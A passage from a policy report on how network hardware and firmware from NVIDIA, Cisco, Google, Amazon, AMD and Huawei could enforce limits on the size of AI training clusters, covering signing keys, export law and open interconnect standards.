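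Cisco hosts its controller in the cloud and uses it to collect measurements from the switches and the servers' network cards. By contrast, most of the management software discussed earlier runs on the operator's own machines. An administrator can still change settings through the controller, but a regulator could ask Cisco for its copy of the network's records and compare them with NVIDIA's. An operator that wanted to hide part of the cluster would have to keep two companies' records consistent.

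The design also shows that NVIDIA and Cisco can make a feature work across their products. Spectrum-X normally combines NVIDIA switches with NVIDIA cards, but Cisco's own switches can provide its performance benefits if the buyer connects them to NVIDIA's cards and enables a licence for finer load balancing. A bandwidth limit could presumably work the same way, with a shared specification instead of one company controlling both the switches and the cards.

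NVIDIA has some power to insist on this. It certifies the racks and storage in Cisco's design, and the whole cluster follows an NVIDIA reference architecture. NVIDIA could make a governance feature a condition of certification. A hyperscaler with its own engineers might do without the certification, but losing it would hurt Cisco, which sells this design to businesses that want a tested system.

### Other companies' chips on NVLink

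NVLink Fusion puts other companies' processors inside NVIDIA's racks, whereas Cisco's design puts another company's switches around them. According to NVIDIA, a cloud company can use the programme to connect its own AI accelerators to one another through NVLink and NVIDIA's switches, or to connect its own CPUs directly to NVIDIA's GPUs.

The first option puts NVIDIA hardware in clusters that might otherwise have none. Up to 72 custom accelerators can communicate through NVLink 6 switches at the same speed as Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA plans to raise that limit to 1,152. A governed switch could count or block these accelerators just as it could NVIDIA's GPUs.

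But NVIDIA wouldn't necessarily control a custom accelerator's firmware. A GPU with firmware signed by NVIDIA could keep a trustworthy list of the chips it had exchanged data with. The designer of a custom accelerator would have to provide that feature itself. The designer would often be a cloud company that also ran the data centre, so it would be writing and signing the firmware that was supposed to constrain it.

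NVIDIA could put the identity check in its own NVLink chip, which joins the accelerator to the network in NVLink Fusion, by giving the chip a private key and a root of trust. The switches would then accept only accelerators with a genuine chip. NVIDIA's descriptions of the programme don't mention such a check. The check would cover only NVLink traffic, so an operator could send gradients through another fast connection if the accelerator had one.

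Amazon may become an important test. Its chip-design subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, will be the first partner for NVHBM, an NVIDIA design for the fast memory beside an accelerator. Annapurna will combine Amazon's chips with this memory and NVLink. NVIDIA would then supply the memory controller and the scale-up network, while Amazon could keep using its own EFA cards between racks.

NVLink Fusion therefore extends NVIDIA's control over the scale-up network but weakens its control over what connects to it. NVIDIA also offers network cards, DPUs, scale-out switches and Mission Control alongside NVLink, but it calls the range modular, and buyers can choose which parts to take. Governance features would cover a whole custom cluster only if NVIDIA sold these parts only as a set.

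### Older and smaller servers

Controls built for NVL72 racks would miss GPUs in the older eight-GPU servers. The share of GPUs in those servers is uncertain because NVIDIA reports revenue by type of customer, not by type of server, but figures Huang gave in October 2025 allow a rough estimate. He counted 4 million Hopper GPUs over that generation's lifetime, excluding China, and projected 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs by the end of 2026. He counted each newer GPU as two because it contains two large chips. If each is counted once, as it is in an NVL72 rack's total of 72, the projection is 10 million.

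Nearly all the Hopper GPUs are in servers with eight GPUs or fewer. Even if every newer GPU had gone into one of Nvidia's rack systems, about 29% of the total would be outside them. If a quarter of the newer GPUs went into smaller servers, the share outside rack systems would be 46%. The one-quarter figure is a guess, but Nvidia does sell Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in eight-GPU servers.

These servers have a smaller share of the computing power than of the GPUs. A Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. If all 10 million newer GPUs were Blackwells, the smaller servers would hold 14% of total capacity in the first case and 35% in the second. Rubin's higher speed would reduce the Hopper share further.

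Even the lower estimate leaves enough GPUs for a frontier run. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, about 145,000 H100s, less than 4% of the Hopper GPUs in Huang's count, could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A control in the network card would catch this run more reliably than one in the rack, because eight-GPU servers have to use the scale-out network for exchanges that an NVL72 can handle over NVLink. The control works only where the cards are NVIDIA's.

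### Monitoring and kill switches

NVIDIA has rejected some of the features that governance would need, even where it controls the right components. In August 2025, the company wrote that its chips shouldn't have kill switches or backdoors because these would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

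NVIDIA is much more willing to monitor its products than to disable them. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, November 2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had discussed location tracking with the company's representatives. He recalled their response as "yeah, of course we can do this." In March 2026, a trade association that includes NVIDIA had called the same requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm Foster's account.

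*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software had previously been optional. NVIDIA plans to use it to verify the identity and location of GPUs during Bureau of Industry and Security inspections. It also plans to make its own physical checks after delivery.

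The announcement shows that NVIDIA can spread a monitoring tool through its terms of sale, without new chips or a new law. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that the company also made participation in a monitoring programme a condition of official partner status. But the new requirement leaves out US companies and, apparently, developers that own their data centres. NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about half the number in xAI's Colossus 1. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalise companies that ignore it.

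NVIDIA's objection to kill switches applies to some cluster controls more than others. A signed count of network traffic only provides information, and a fixed set needs no remote access after the sale. The adjustable cap is harder to defend on NVIDIA's terms because a regulator could use it to cut off connections in a working cluster, and a 30-day authorisation for each rack is in effect a slow kill switch.

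People who favour hardware governance can reply that a documented feature isn't a secret backdoor. With a public design like Petrie and Aarne's, users could inspect the rules before buying the hardware, and requiring several approvals could stop any single government from rewriting those rules.

Disclosing a cluster limit publicly would answer the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about security. NVIDIA's August 2025 statement cites the Clipper chip, a US government device that encrypted phone calls and was designed to let officials recover the keys. The government announced that feature in 1993, and the following year the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while defeating the government's access. Openness let people find the flaw but didn't prevent it. A cluster limit would need similar outside testing before anyone relied on it.

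### What NVIDIA stands to gain or lose

Nvidia sells to the operators that a cluster limit would constrain, so it has little reason to add one unless its rivals must too. A buyer choosing between two similar racks would probably prefer the one that never needs a regulator's approval. Nvidia has also opposed restrictions on its sales. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company led a successful campaign in 2025 to remove a measure from the annual defence bill that would have given US buyers priority for AI chips.

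A mandate could also benefit NVIDIA. If compliance required GPUs, network cards and switches to share an identity scheme, buyers might find it easier to buy them all from NVIDIA than to make Arista's or Cisco's equipment compatible. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing an open standard, though that would take longer than asking NVIDIA to build a scheme itself.

NVIDIA has less to lose in China than it used to. Eastland reports that the company made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, about 2% of its total revenue, and had stopped selling the H200 under licence. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The larger commercial risk may be that buyers in other countries come to see its equipment as subject to American control.

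### China's objections

China's government raised that concern in the summer of 2025, shortly after US lawmakers proposed location checks for exported chips. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU that the company had designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features.

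The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but its concern was understandable. A feature that reports to the US government would be unwelcome in a Chinese data centre even if it worked exactly as described. A cluster limit would be even less welcome, especially if someone abroad could adjust it.

China also legally limits how closely NVIDIA can integrate its products. When China's market regulator approved NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it barred NVIDIA from forcing Chinese customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. NVIDIA also had to keep its GPUs compatible with other companies' networks, and Mellanox's equipment compatible with other companies' accelerators. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced in September 2025 that it had made a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken China's antimonopoly law.

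These conditions conflict with the simplest form of integrated enforcement, in which NVIDIA's GPUs would exchange data only through network cards that have an NVIDIA certificate. Chinese customers could then no longer combine the GPUs with other companies' cards. NVIDIA could avoid the conflict by letting rivals join the identity scheme or by selling a different version in China. But a Chinese version without the restriction would defeat the purpose of an export-control measure, and a version with it might be impossible to sell.

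### What a stolen signing key could do

Centralising control at NVIDIA would make enforcement easier, but it would also make the theft of NVIDIA's signing keys more dangerous. Suppose the company put a cluster limit in the firmware of its network cards. Someone who stole the key for those cards could sign a version without the limit and install it on any card that accepted the key, without having to break into each card separately. A hostile government with the key could also sign firmware that disabled other countries' clusters, if it found a way to deliver the update.

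NVIDIA has lost signing credentials before. In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole two of its expired certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA programs. The certificates weren't for data-centre firmware, which NVIDIA may protect more carefully. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the cryptocurrency mining limiter from its graphics cards. A limit on frontier training would give much more capable attackers a reason to try to steal NVIDIA's signing credentials.

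An operator may not need a stolen key. If NVIDIA introduced the limit in a firmware update, the previous version would still have a valid signature, and an operator could reinstall it unless the device blocked downgrades. Manufacturers can block them with a permanent hardware counter that records the oldest version the device will accept. NVIDIA would have to raise the counter when it introduced the limit, and owners could then no longer return to older firmware if the update caused problems.

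Requiring two signatures would reduce the damage from one stolen key. For example, a card could accept new firmware only if both NVIDIA and an independent body had signed it. Stealing NVIDIA's key would then not be enough, and neither organisation could secretly remove the limit alone. The drawback is that if NVIDIA found a serious flaw, every affected data centre would have to wait for the second signature before installing the fix.

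Separate keys for different products would also help, because a stolen network card key would not let a thief remove limits in the NVLink switches or GPUs. Clusters that mix vendors already have some of this protection, since dividing control between companies makes a rule harder to remove as well as harder to introduce. In Cisco's design, a thief with NVIDIA's network card key could change the cards at both ends of a connection but not the software on a Cisco switch between them, so a second limit in that switch would still hold.

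A government that wanted to use the key might seek a court order instead of stealing it. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to create and sign software that would help investigators unlock an iPhone. Apple challenged the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. A foreign buyer of Nvidia hardware would have to consider whether a US court could order the company to sign similar software.

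### What the law could require

The Chip Security Act is the closest Congress has come to requiring controls in AI hardware. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it. By 3 December, according to Eastland, every congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final version. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has approved one every year for more than half a century.

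The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor the inventory. Newsroom America describes three options in the draft: officials could inspect the facilities, companies could declare where their chips are, or the GPUs could send location signals. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected a prohibited user had obtained their chips. NVIDIA might be able to comply using Fleet Intelligence and physical inspections, without changing its hardware.

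None of this limits the size of a cluster, and the published accounts describe duties for chips, not networking equipment. The bill introduced in 2025 covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as defined by their export-control classifications. That would probably include a complete NVL72 rack with the NVLink switches inside it, but probably not an InfiniBand or Ethernet switch sold separately. Even for the rack, the duty would be to report its location, not which other racks it was exchanging data with.

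Two other measures come closer to regulating clusters. In November 2026, the Commerce Department adopted a rule that takes a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from using overseas clusters large enough to train advanced models. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the department explicit authority to regulate this kind of rental. Both measures concern who may use a cluster, so a cloud company could comply by checking its customers' identities, and neither would necessarily lead to a limit in the hardware.

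The Commerce Department may not need a new law to go further on exports. It already has broad power to permit or block sales of advanced chips, and it can attach conditions to a licence. For instance, it could license a shipment of NVL72 racks only if their network cards ran firmware that limits bandwidth. NVIDIA would then have a strong reason to develop that firmware, since it couldn't make the sale otherwise. If a buyer used Amazon-style cards instead, the condition would have to require the bandwidth limit itself rather than name NVIDIA's product.

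Export law wouldn't cover a US developer training a model in a US data centre. Executive Order 14110's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry, but that power doesn't extend to capping the size of a company's cluster. A permanent limit on domestic training would almost certainly need a new statute. To avoid the gaps in Nvidia's coverage, the statute would have to apply to anyone who makes or operates the connections between AI chips, including cloud companies that build network cards only for themselves.

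## Whether rival systems offer equivalent controls

A rule that covered only NVIDIA's equipment would miss much of the hardware that frontier developers use. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, according to its post *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*. Each type of chip runs on a different network, so the best control points differ too. Google can separate parts of a cluster by moving mirrors in its optical switches, while Amazon's strongest control is in its network cards. AMD relies on other companies for its switches. Huawei designs nearly everything itself but is under Chinese jurisdiction.

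### Google's optical switches

In an NVL72 rack, GPUs exchange data through separate switch chips. Each Google TPU instead contains a small switch, and data pass from chip to chip to reach their destination. Google calls this scale-up network the inter-chip interconnect (ICI).

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google managed this network for TPU v4, a chip four generations older than its current ones. Each rack held 64 TPUs in a 4 × 4 × 4 block called a cube. Fixed links joined the chips within a cube, and 96 optical links connected each cube to optical circuit switches. These switches contain tiny mirrors that direct light from one fibre into another, so two cubes could exchange data over ICI only if the mirrors created a path between them. A full pod had 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips, and 48 optical switches.

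Google's software set up a new arrangement for each large job:

1. The user asked for a block of chips of a certain shape, such as 8 × 8 × 16.
2. Borg, Google's scheduler, chose enough free cubes and published a request to connect them.
3. A program called Pod Manager read the request and told the optical switches where to point their mirrors.
4. Once the links were working, Borg sent the user's program to the chosen machines, which checked their own hardware before running it.
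5. Another program set the routes between chips, and the job began.

Google designed this system to work around broken hardware, but a regulator could use it to cap cluster size. Under a limit of 1,024 chips, Pod Manager would not connect more than 16 cubes for one job. In an NVIDIA cluster, an administrator can avoid the scheduler by starting a program directly on the machines. Doing the same on a TPU v4 pod wouldn't by itself join separate cubes over ICI, because someone would also have to move the mirrors.

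A regulator would also have fewer devices to secure with TPUs. A system of 4,096 TPUs uses 48 optical switches, while the same number of GPUs in NVL72 racks takes 57 racks with 513 NVLink switch trays. But all 48 optical switches would need the control, because each one takes two links from every cube. An operator who took over one switch could join the cubes with 50 GB/s links, 50,000 times the strict limit of 1 MB/s discussed earlier.

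Optical switches are much less useful for observing a cluster. They only redirect light, so they can't count bytes, read an address or check which chip is at the end of a fibre. Google relied on a database of racks, switches and cables to track what was connected. If an operator moved some fibres and edited the database, a regulator who monitored only the switches' mirrors would be wrong about which chips were connected. Inspectors would have to check the cables, or the TPUs would have to sign a list of the neighbours they detected on each link.

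Google wouldn't need to persuade a supplier to change the optical equipment. Liu, Urata and colleagues (2023) report in *Lightwave Fabrics* that the company developed its optical switches and transceivers in-house. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) list security among the benefits of a network that can be rearranged. According to Zu and colleagues, part of this benefit is that each job has sole use of its links, so one user's traffic doesn't cross another's.

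### A frontier run inside one pod

A bandwidth limit at the pod boundary makes sense if the pod is an NVL72 rack, because a frontier run needs dozens or hundreds of such racks. Google's pods are much larger. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, all connected by ICI. NAND Research reports that TPU 8t also uses optical circuit switching.

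Each TPU 8t can perform 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 4-bit numbers. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, one superpod would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. With 8-bit numbers, which halve the speed, it would take 48 days. An operator could therefore train a model that California law counts as a frontier model without sending any gradients outside the pod, so a limit at the boundary would not affect the run.

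The largest runs would still extend beyond one superpod. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying that many jobs use tens of thousands of chips or more. These jobs need Virgo, Google's scale-out network, which can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data centre, or about 14 superpods. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, say that Google can connect over a million TPUs across several sites. A limit on Virgo could therefore stop Google's biggest runs, but it would still allow large runs within a single superpod.

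A regulator could set the boundary at the cube instead. If TPU 8t still uses cubes of 64 chips, each has 13.8 terabytes of fast memory, almost the same as a GB200 rack. By Lucid's estimate of the memory needed, that should be enough to serve a current frontier model. One cube would take about 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations with 8-bit numbers. The regulator could require Google to keep the mirrors from connecting cubes meant only for inference.

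The cubes would still need a separate limit on their scale-out connections. For TPU v4, Google managed the slower data-centre network separately from the optical switches. A limit on Virgo would have to cover all of its several parallel networks, which have independent control systems. Virgo can also connect up to 80,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs in one data centre, so a limit built into it could cover NVIDIA's chips as well as Google's. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that engineers can already monitor Virgo at intervals of less than a millisecond and automatically find machines that are slowing a job.

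A label such as "inference chip" wouldn't solve the problem either. Google's TPU 8i, designed mainly for inference and reinforcement learning, comes in pods of up to 1,152 chips, of which 1,024 can be active at once. The other 128 are presumably spares, which would suit a fixed set because the owner could replace failed chips without adding any to the pod. But 1,024 of these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine months using 4-bit numbers.

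It isn't clear how widely Google has deployed these systems. In July, Pichai (2026) listed TPU 8t and 8i among the company's offerings in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* still described both as "coming soon". Google may have been using them internally before offering them widely to customers.

### Amazon's network cards

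Amazon's current AI chip, Trainium3, reached general release in December 2025, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories* (2025). AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) says a system called an UltraServer combines up to 144 of these chips. Amazon's scale-up network, NeuronLink, connects them through a switch called NeuronSwitch-v1. Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) says the switch is based on technology from Astera Labs, a US chip company, so Amazon may need outside help to change it.

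One UltraServer is far too small for a frontier run. It would take 22 years to reach 10²⁶ operations with 8-bit numbers. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 400 UltraServers, which would have to exchange gradients through Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA). AWS lists 28,800 Gb/s of EFA bandwidth for 144 chips, or 25 GB/s per chip. That is half the scale-out bandwidth of a GPU in a GB200 rack and an eighth of a Rubin GPU's. AWS lists NeuronLink at 2 terabytes per second per chip. If this counts both directions, a chip can send data about 40 times as fast inside its UltraServer as outside.

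EFA runs on Amazon's Nitro cards, whose rules customers can't change. To use EFA, a customer puts its servers in a "security group" and allows the members to exchange data. Amazon's central software keeps the membership list, and the Nitro cards enforce it.

A security group is already close to an adjustable cap on cluster size. If the limit were 10,000 chips, Amazon could count the chips in each group and refuse to add more once a group reached that number. The same rule could cover NVIDIA GPUs that Amazon connects through EFA. A customer might try to combine two groups by sending gradients through an ordinary server, so Amazon would also have to limit traffic between groups. This would be easier than in a data centre with several suppliers, because Amazon's own cards carry that traffic.

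Nitro also provides a precedent for outside review. In 2023, the security company NCC Group examined the system's design and found no gaps in Amazon's claim that its employees can't log in to Nitro servers or read customers' data on them. A regulator could commission a similar review of a cluster limit. But NCC Group examined a promise to protect customers from Amazon's staff, and a cluster limit might have to stop Amazon from using its own chips.

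Amazon now offers AI Factories, which put its systems in customers' own buildings. Amazon says that each one operates like a private AWS region, so it can presumably keep control of the Nitro cards. But the customer would control physical access to the servers and could try to connect them with cables that bypass the cards.

Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, could divide this control between two companies. Converge Digest reports that the chip will support NVLink Fusion, so a rule covering traffic inside and outside the scale-up domain would require NVIDIA and Amazon to agree on how to identify the chips.

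### AMD's Helios racks

AMD's Helios looks much more like an NVL72 rack. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs with a combined scale-up bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second, the same total that NVIDIA's technical articles give for Vera Rubin. The scale-up network, UALoE, uses UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, over Ethernet.

AMD supplies a program called Fabric Manager to set up and monitor this network. The vPods feature divides the GPUs into isolated groups, much like NVIDIA's partitions. It would need similar changes before it could constrain the operator.

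Helios's hardware makes it difficult to put the whole control in one switch, because each GPU has 18 independent connections spread across separate switch trays. The system can keep running if one path fails. If AMD counts bandwidth in both directions, as NVIDIA does, each connection can send about 100 GB/s. An operator who removed the limit from only one connection would therefore have a very fast link between GPUs.

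AMD doesn't necessarily make those switches. HPE announced in December 2025 that its version of Helios would use a scale-up switch developed with Broadcom. The GPUs, the switch chips and the finished switches could therefore come from three companies. To build a limit into the switches, AMD would need HPE and Broadcom to implement it, and other server makers to do the same in their own versions of Helios.

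AMD supplies the network cards that connect racks but relies on other companies for the switches. Its Pensando Vulcano cards provide up to 300 GB/s per GPU, 50% more than Rubin's scale-out bandwidth. In its cost comparison for a 32,000-GPU cluster, AMD assumes 1,500 switches based on Broadcom's Tomahawk chips. As with NVIDIA's cards, a limit in the card firmware would work with any make of switch.

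AMD also advertises Helios as a way to avoid a proprietary interconnect. It could block its GPUs from exchanging data through any card without an AMD certificate, but this would undermine one of the product's selling points. In July 2026, some of AMD's performance claims for Helios still came from simulations and carried a warning that results might change once the products were on the market.

### What UALink and Ultra Ethernet provide

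Two open standards could make control possible across several companies' products. UALink covers the scale-up network. Its first specification, published in April 2025, allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod. Ultra Ethernet covers the scale-out network, and its first specification followed in June 2025.

Both standards include optional encryption and authentication. UALink can encrypt traffic between accelerators and let the recipient check that nobody has changed it. Operators can also divide a UALink pod into virtual pods, so that the accelerators in each one can communicate only with each other. This provides the isolation a fixed set needs, but the operator chooses which accelerators belong to each virtual pod.

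Ultra Ethernet has a closer equivalent to encrypted cluster formation. Devices can join a "secure domain" whose members share a secret key and use it to derive the keys that encrypt and authenticate their messages. A network card outside the domain can't read these messages or create valid ones, even if it is on the same switch. Whoever distributes the domain key therefore decides which devices can join.

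Suppose a regulator controlled that key and gave it only to 10,000 approved cards. The operator could add 5,000 more to the network, but the approved cards would reject their traffic. This would work with cards and switches from many companies. But the operator could avoid the limit by turning encryption off, so the cards or accelerators would also have to reject ordinary Ethernet traffic.

The shared domain key is another weakness. Someone who extracted it from one card could give it to unapproved devices, whereas Petrie and Aarne's design has no single key for the whole cluster. Replacing the key every day would limit the damage unless the attacker could extract each new one. The regulator would need to know that every card protected its copy.

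Some suppliers offer the features these controls would need. Broadcom's Thor Ultra card, announced in October 2025, supports Ultra Ethernet, secure boot, signed firmware and attestation. A regulator could check these signatures before releasing a domain key. But the consortia that wrote the standards wanted to protect customers' data, and neither standard requires a company to limit how many accelerators a customer can connect.

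In a mixed cluster, it would also be unclear who had to fix a failed limit. AMD might make the GPUs, Broadcom the network cards and Arista the switches, while the operator ran the program that distributed the keys. Each could reasonably blame another. A law could make the operator responsible for the whole cluster and require every supplier to provide a working control. Inspectors would then know whom to question, but an operator who wanted to break the rule could still choose the weakest product that met the standard.

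Broadcom may be the most useful supplier to start with after NVIDIA, because its switch chips appear in many brands of equipment. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* says that Broadcom also designs Google's TPU 8t chip, while MediaTek works on Google's inference chips. But this design work doesn't give Broadcom authority over Google's firmware, and a switch chip can't identify every accelerator behind it without support from the accelerators or network cards.

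### Huawei's supernodes

Huawei designs accelerators, CPUs, network equipment and management software, so it could coordinate a cluster limit across its own products. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 CPUs in a scale-up network called Unified Bus. A second network connects each of these "supernodes" to the others, and a third connects them to the rest of the data centre.

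Huawei's 2025 paper *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a system similar in some ways to Amazon's. Each server has a Qingtian card, Huawei's version of a DPU. Programs on these cards assign hardware to customers and configure the network links, so Huawei could enforce membership rules on the cards instead of relying on software that a customer controls. But the paper is about cloud services and doesn't show that the cards could resist an operator with physical access.

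In September 2025, Huawei said it had delivered more than 300 of these supernodes, or about 115,000 accelerators. It planned to release the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 accelerators, in the fourth quarter of 2026, and a version with 15,488 a year later. These systems would create the same problem as Google's large pods.

The table compares one scale-up domain of each system, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The AMD figure uses the GPU speed reported by Tom's Hardware, and the Huawei figure uses the speed the company announced before release.

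| System | Accelerators in one domain | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | 144 | 22 years |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 6.3 years |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 5.5 years |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1 year |
| Google TPU 8t superpod | 9,600 | 48 days |

A law that allowed unlimited traffic within "one scale-up domain" would therefore give Google and Huawei much more freedom than Amazon or AMD. It would also encourage other companies to build larger domains. A regulator could avoid both problems by defining the pod by its total computing speed, then requiring extra boundaries inside a Google or Huawei system.

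The US government has little influence over how Huawei would implement such boundaries. It has restricted exports to the company since 2019, so it can't attach a condition to a routine sale as it might with NVIDIA. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could break US export rules. The warning might discourage foreign companies from buying the chips, but it gives the US no way to change a Huawei network card.

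China's government could presumably order Huawei to add a cluster limit. It would then have to decide who could inspect the design and who could approve larger clusters. American officials would be no more likely to trust a secret Chinese control than Chinese officials would be to trust one from NVIDIA. A limit for domestic use might work without foreign inspectors, but it wouldn't assure other countries that China was keeping an agreement.

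### One standard for every vendor

A common standard could let a verifier check clusters without needing every company to use the same network. Parts of such a standard already exist. The industry group DMTF publishes a protocol called SPDM, which lets one device request another's certificate and signed measurements. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have jointly developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into chips. The IETF's attestation architecture also allows one component to collect evidence from others, as when a router gathers signed statements from the cards plugged into it.

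These standards mostly identify individual devices. To show which devices form a cluster, a common standard would also have to define the signed lists of exchange partners described earlier, so that a verifier could combine lists from different companies' chips.

The amount of data would be manageable. If 100,000 accelerators each listed 1,000 partners using 16-byte identifiers, the identifiers would total 1.6 gigabytes per report. Agreeing on what counts as a connection would be harder, because replicas that share a storage server might be exchanging gradients through it or just loading the same model. The standard would have to cover forwarding through storage servers and network cards, and set a threshold for how much data two accelerators must exchange to count as part of one cluster.

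Even with a common format, some signatures would be more trustworthy than others. A manufacturer could sign firmware that leaves certain devices off the list. If a Broadcom card exchanged data with an AMD card, AMD's record might expose an omission in Broadcom's. But a company that made both ends of the connection could remove the exchange from both records. The standard would therefore provide weaker cross-checks inside a fully integrated system, such as Google's or Huawei's, than in a mixed cluster.

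Even one machine may need several certificates. Google's new TPU 8tx, intended mainly for confidential inference, combines the same silicon as TPU 8t with an AMD CPU. A verifier would need evidence from both companies and some way to confirm that the CPU and TPU were in the same machine. Otherwise, an operator could show genuine certificates from a CPU in one building and a TPU in another.

Chinese and American companies already cooperate on some network standards. Alibaba joined UALink's board in 2025, alongside companies including AMD, Amazon and Google. They can agree on a message format without trusting one another's signing keys. An international verifier could accept Huawei's signatures as evidence about a Chinese cluster, but would probably want physical checks before treating them as proof.

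Network taps like those Cankaya proposes could provide some of that evidence without a shared root of trust. In a TPU v4 pod, all the ICI links between cubes ran through optical fibre, so inspectors might be able to add splitters there, though these would not cover the electrical connections inside each cube. Inspectors could also tap fibre between Huawei supernodes without Huawei's signing keys, if China let them into the building.

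Taps and signed lists would work better together. If a list showed no traffic between two groups of chips but a tap recorded terabytes passing between them, the verifier would have a contradiction to investigate. The tap would also give a manufacturer less reason to issue false statements. But using both requires access to data centres as well as a technical standard, so the standard alone would solve only part of the problem.

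### Who would control whom

The final comparison covers both the hardware and the companies that run it. The entries describe each company's usual arrangement, and "presumably" marks points that have little public documentation.

| Question | NVIDIA | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the scale-up switches? | NVIDIA | Google, with Broadcom helping on the TPU | Amazon, using Astera Labs technology | Server makers, such as HPE with Broadcom | Huawei |
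| Who supplies the scale-out network? | NVIDIA or others | Google | Amazon | Several companies | Huawei |
| Who makes the network card? | NVIDIA or the cloud company | Not stated for TPU 8t | Amazon | AMD | Huawei |
| Who supplies the management software? | NVIDIA or others | Google | Amazon | AMD and others | Huawei |
| Who signs the firmware? | NVIDIA for its own parts | Google, presumably | Amazon for Nitro | Each supplier, presumably | Huawei, presumably |
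| Could the existing system limit membership centrally? | Within a rack; less reliably between racks | Yes, between cubes in a pod | Yes, through Nitro | Within a rack | Probably |
| Does the designer also run the cluster? | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Which government has most influence? | United States | United States | United States | United States | China |

Google and Amazon have stronger central control over the clusters they run than NVIDIA has over its customers' clusters. Google can use its scheduler and optical switches to control which cubes of chips work together, and Amazon can use its cards to enforce a membership list across many servers. NVIDIA can impose similar controls inside a rack, but its customers may use other companies' networks between racks. AMD has even less control over the complete system. Huawei could probably match Google or Amazon if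 it built a limit into its existing cards and management software.

But a company that designs and operates a cluster would be enforcing the limit against itself. Google also trains frontier models, and Pichai said in July 2026 that it had begun its most ambitious pretraining run yet, for Gemini 4. If a run like that needed more chips than a rule allowed, Google could change Pod Manager and approve the new version. An outsider who checked the new version's signature could confirm only that it came from Google.

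NVIDIA's controls usually restrict a company other than NVIDIA. A developer that wanted to exceed a limit would have to get NVIDIA to sign new firmware or defeat the existing protection. A secret change would therefore require help from another company, whose staff might refuse or report it. NVIDIA still isn't neutral, since it wants the developer to keep buying GPUs.

Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reports that Google now supplies TPU systems, with optical networking and software, to customers' data centres and to other cloud providers, including Oracle and Crux AI. If Google kept control of the signing keys, it could act as a separate check on those operators, much as NVIDIA could.

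That arrangement would give Google power over some of its competitors. Anthropic uses TPUs to develop models that compete with Gemini, so it might object if Google could restrict its cluster. Google also has a financial reason to avoid interrupting Anthropic's work. The Information reports that Google guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt to help Fluidstack deliver TPUs to Anthropic. A regulator would therefore have to watch for favourable treatment as well as unfair restrictions. Amazon has a similar conflict because it trains its own Nova models and has invested in Anthropic.

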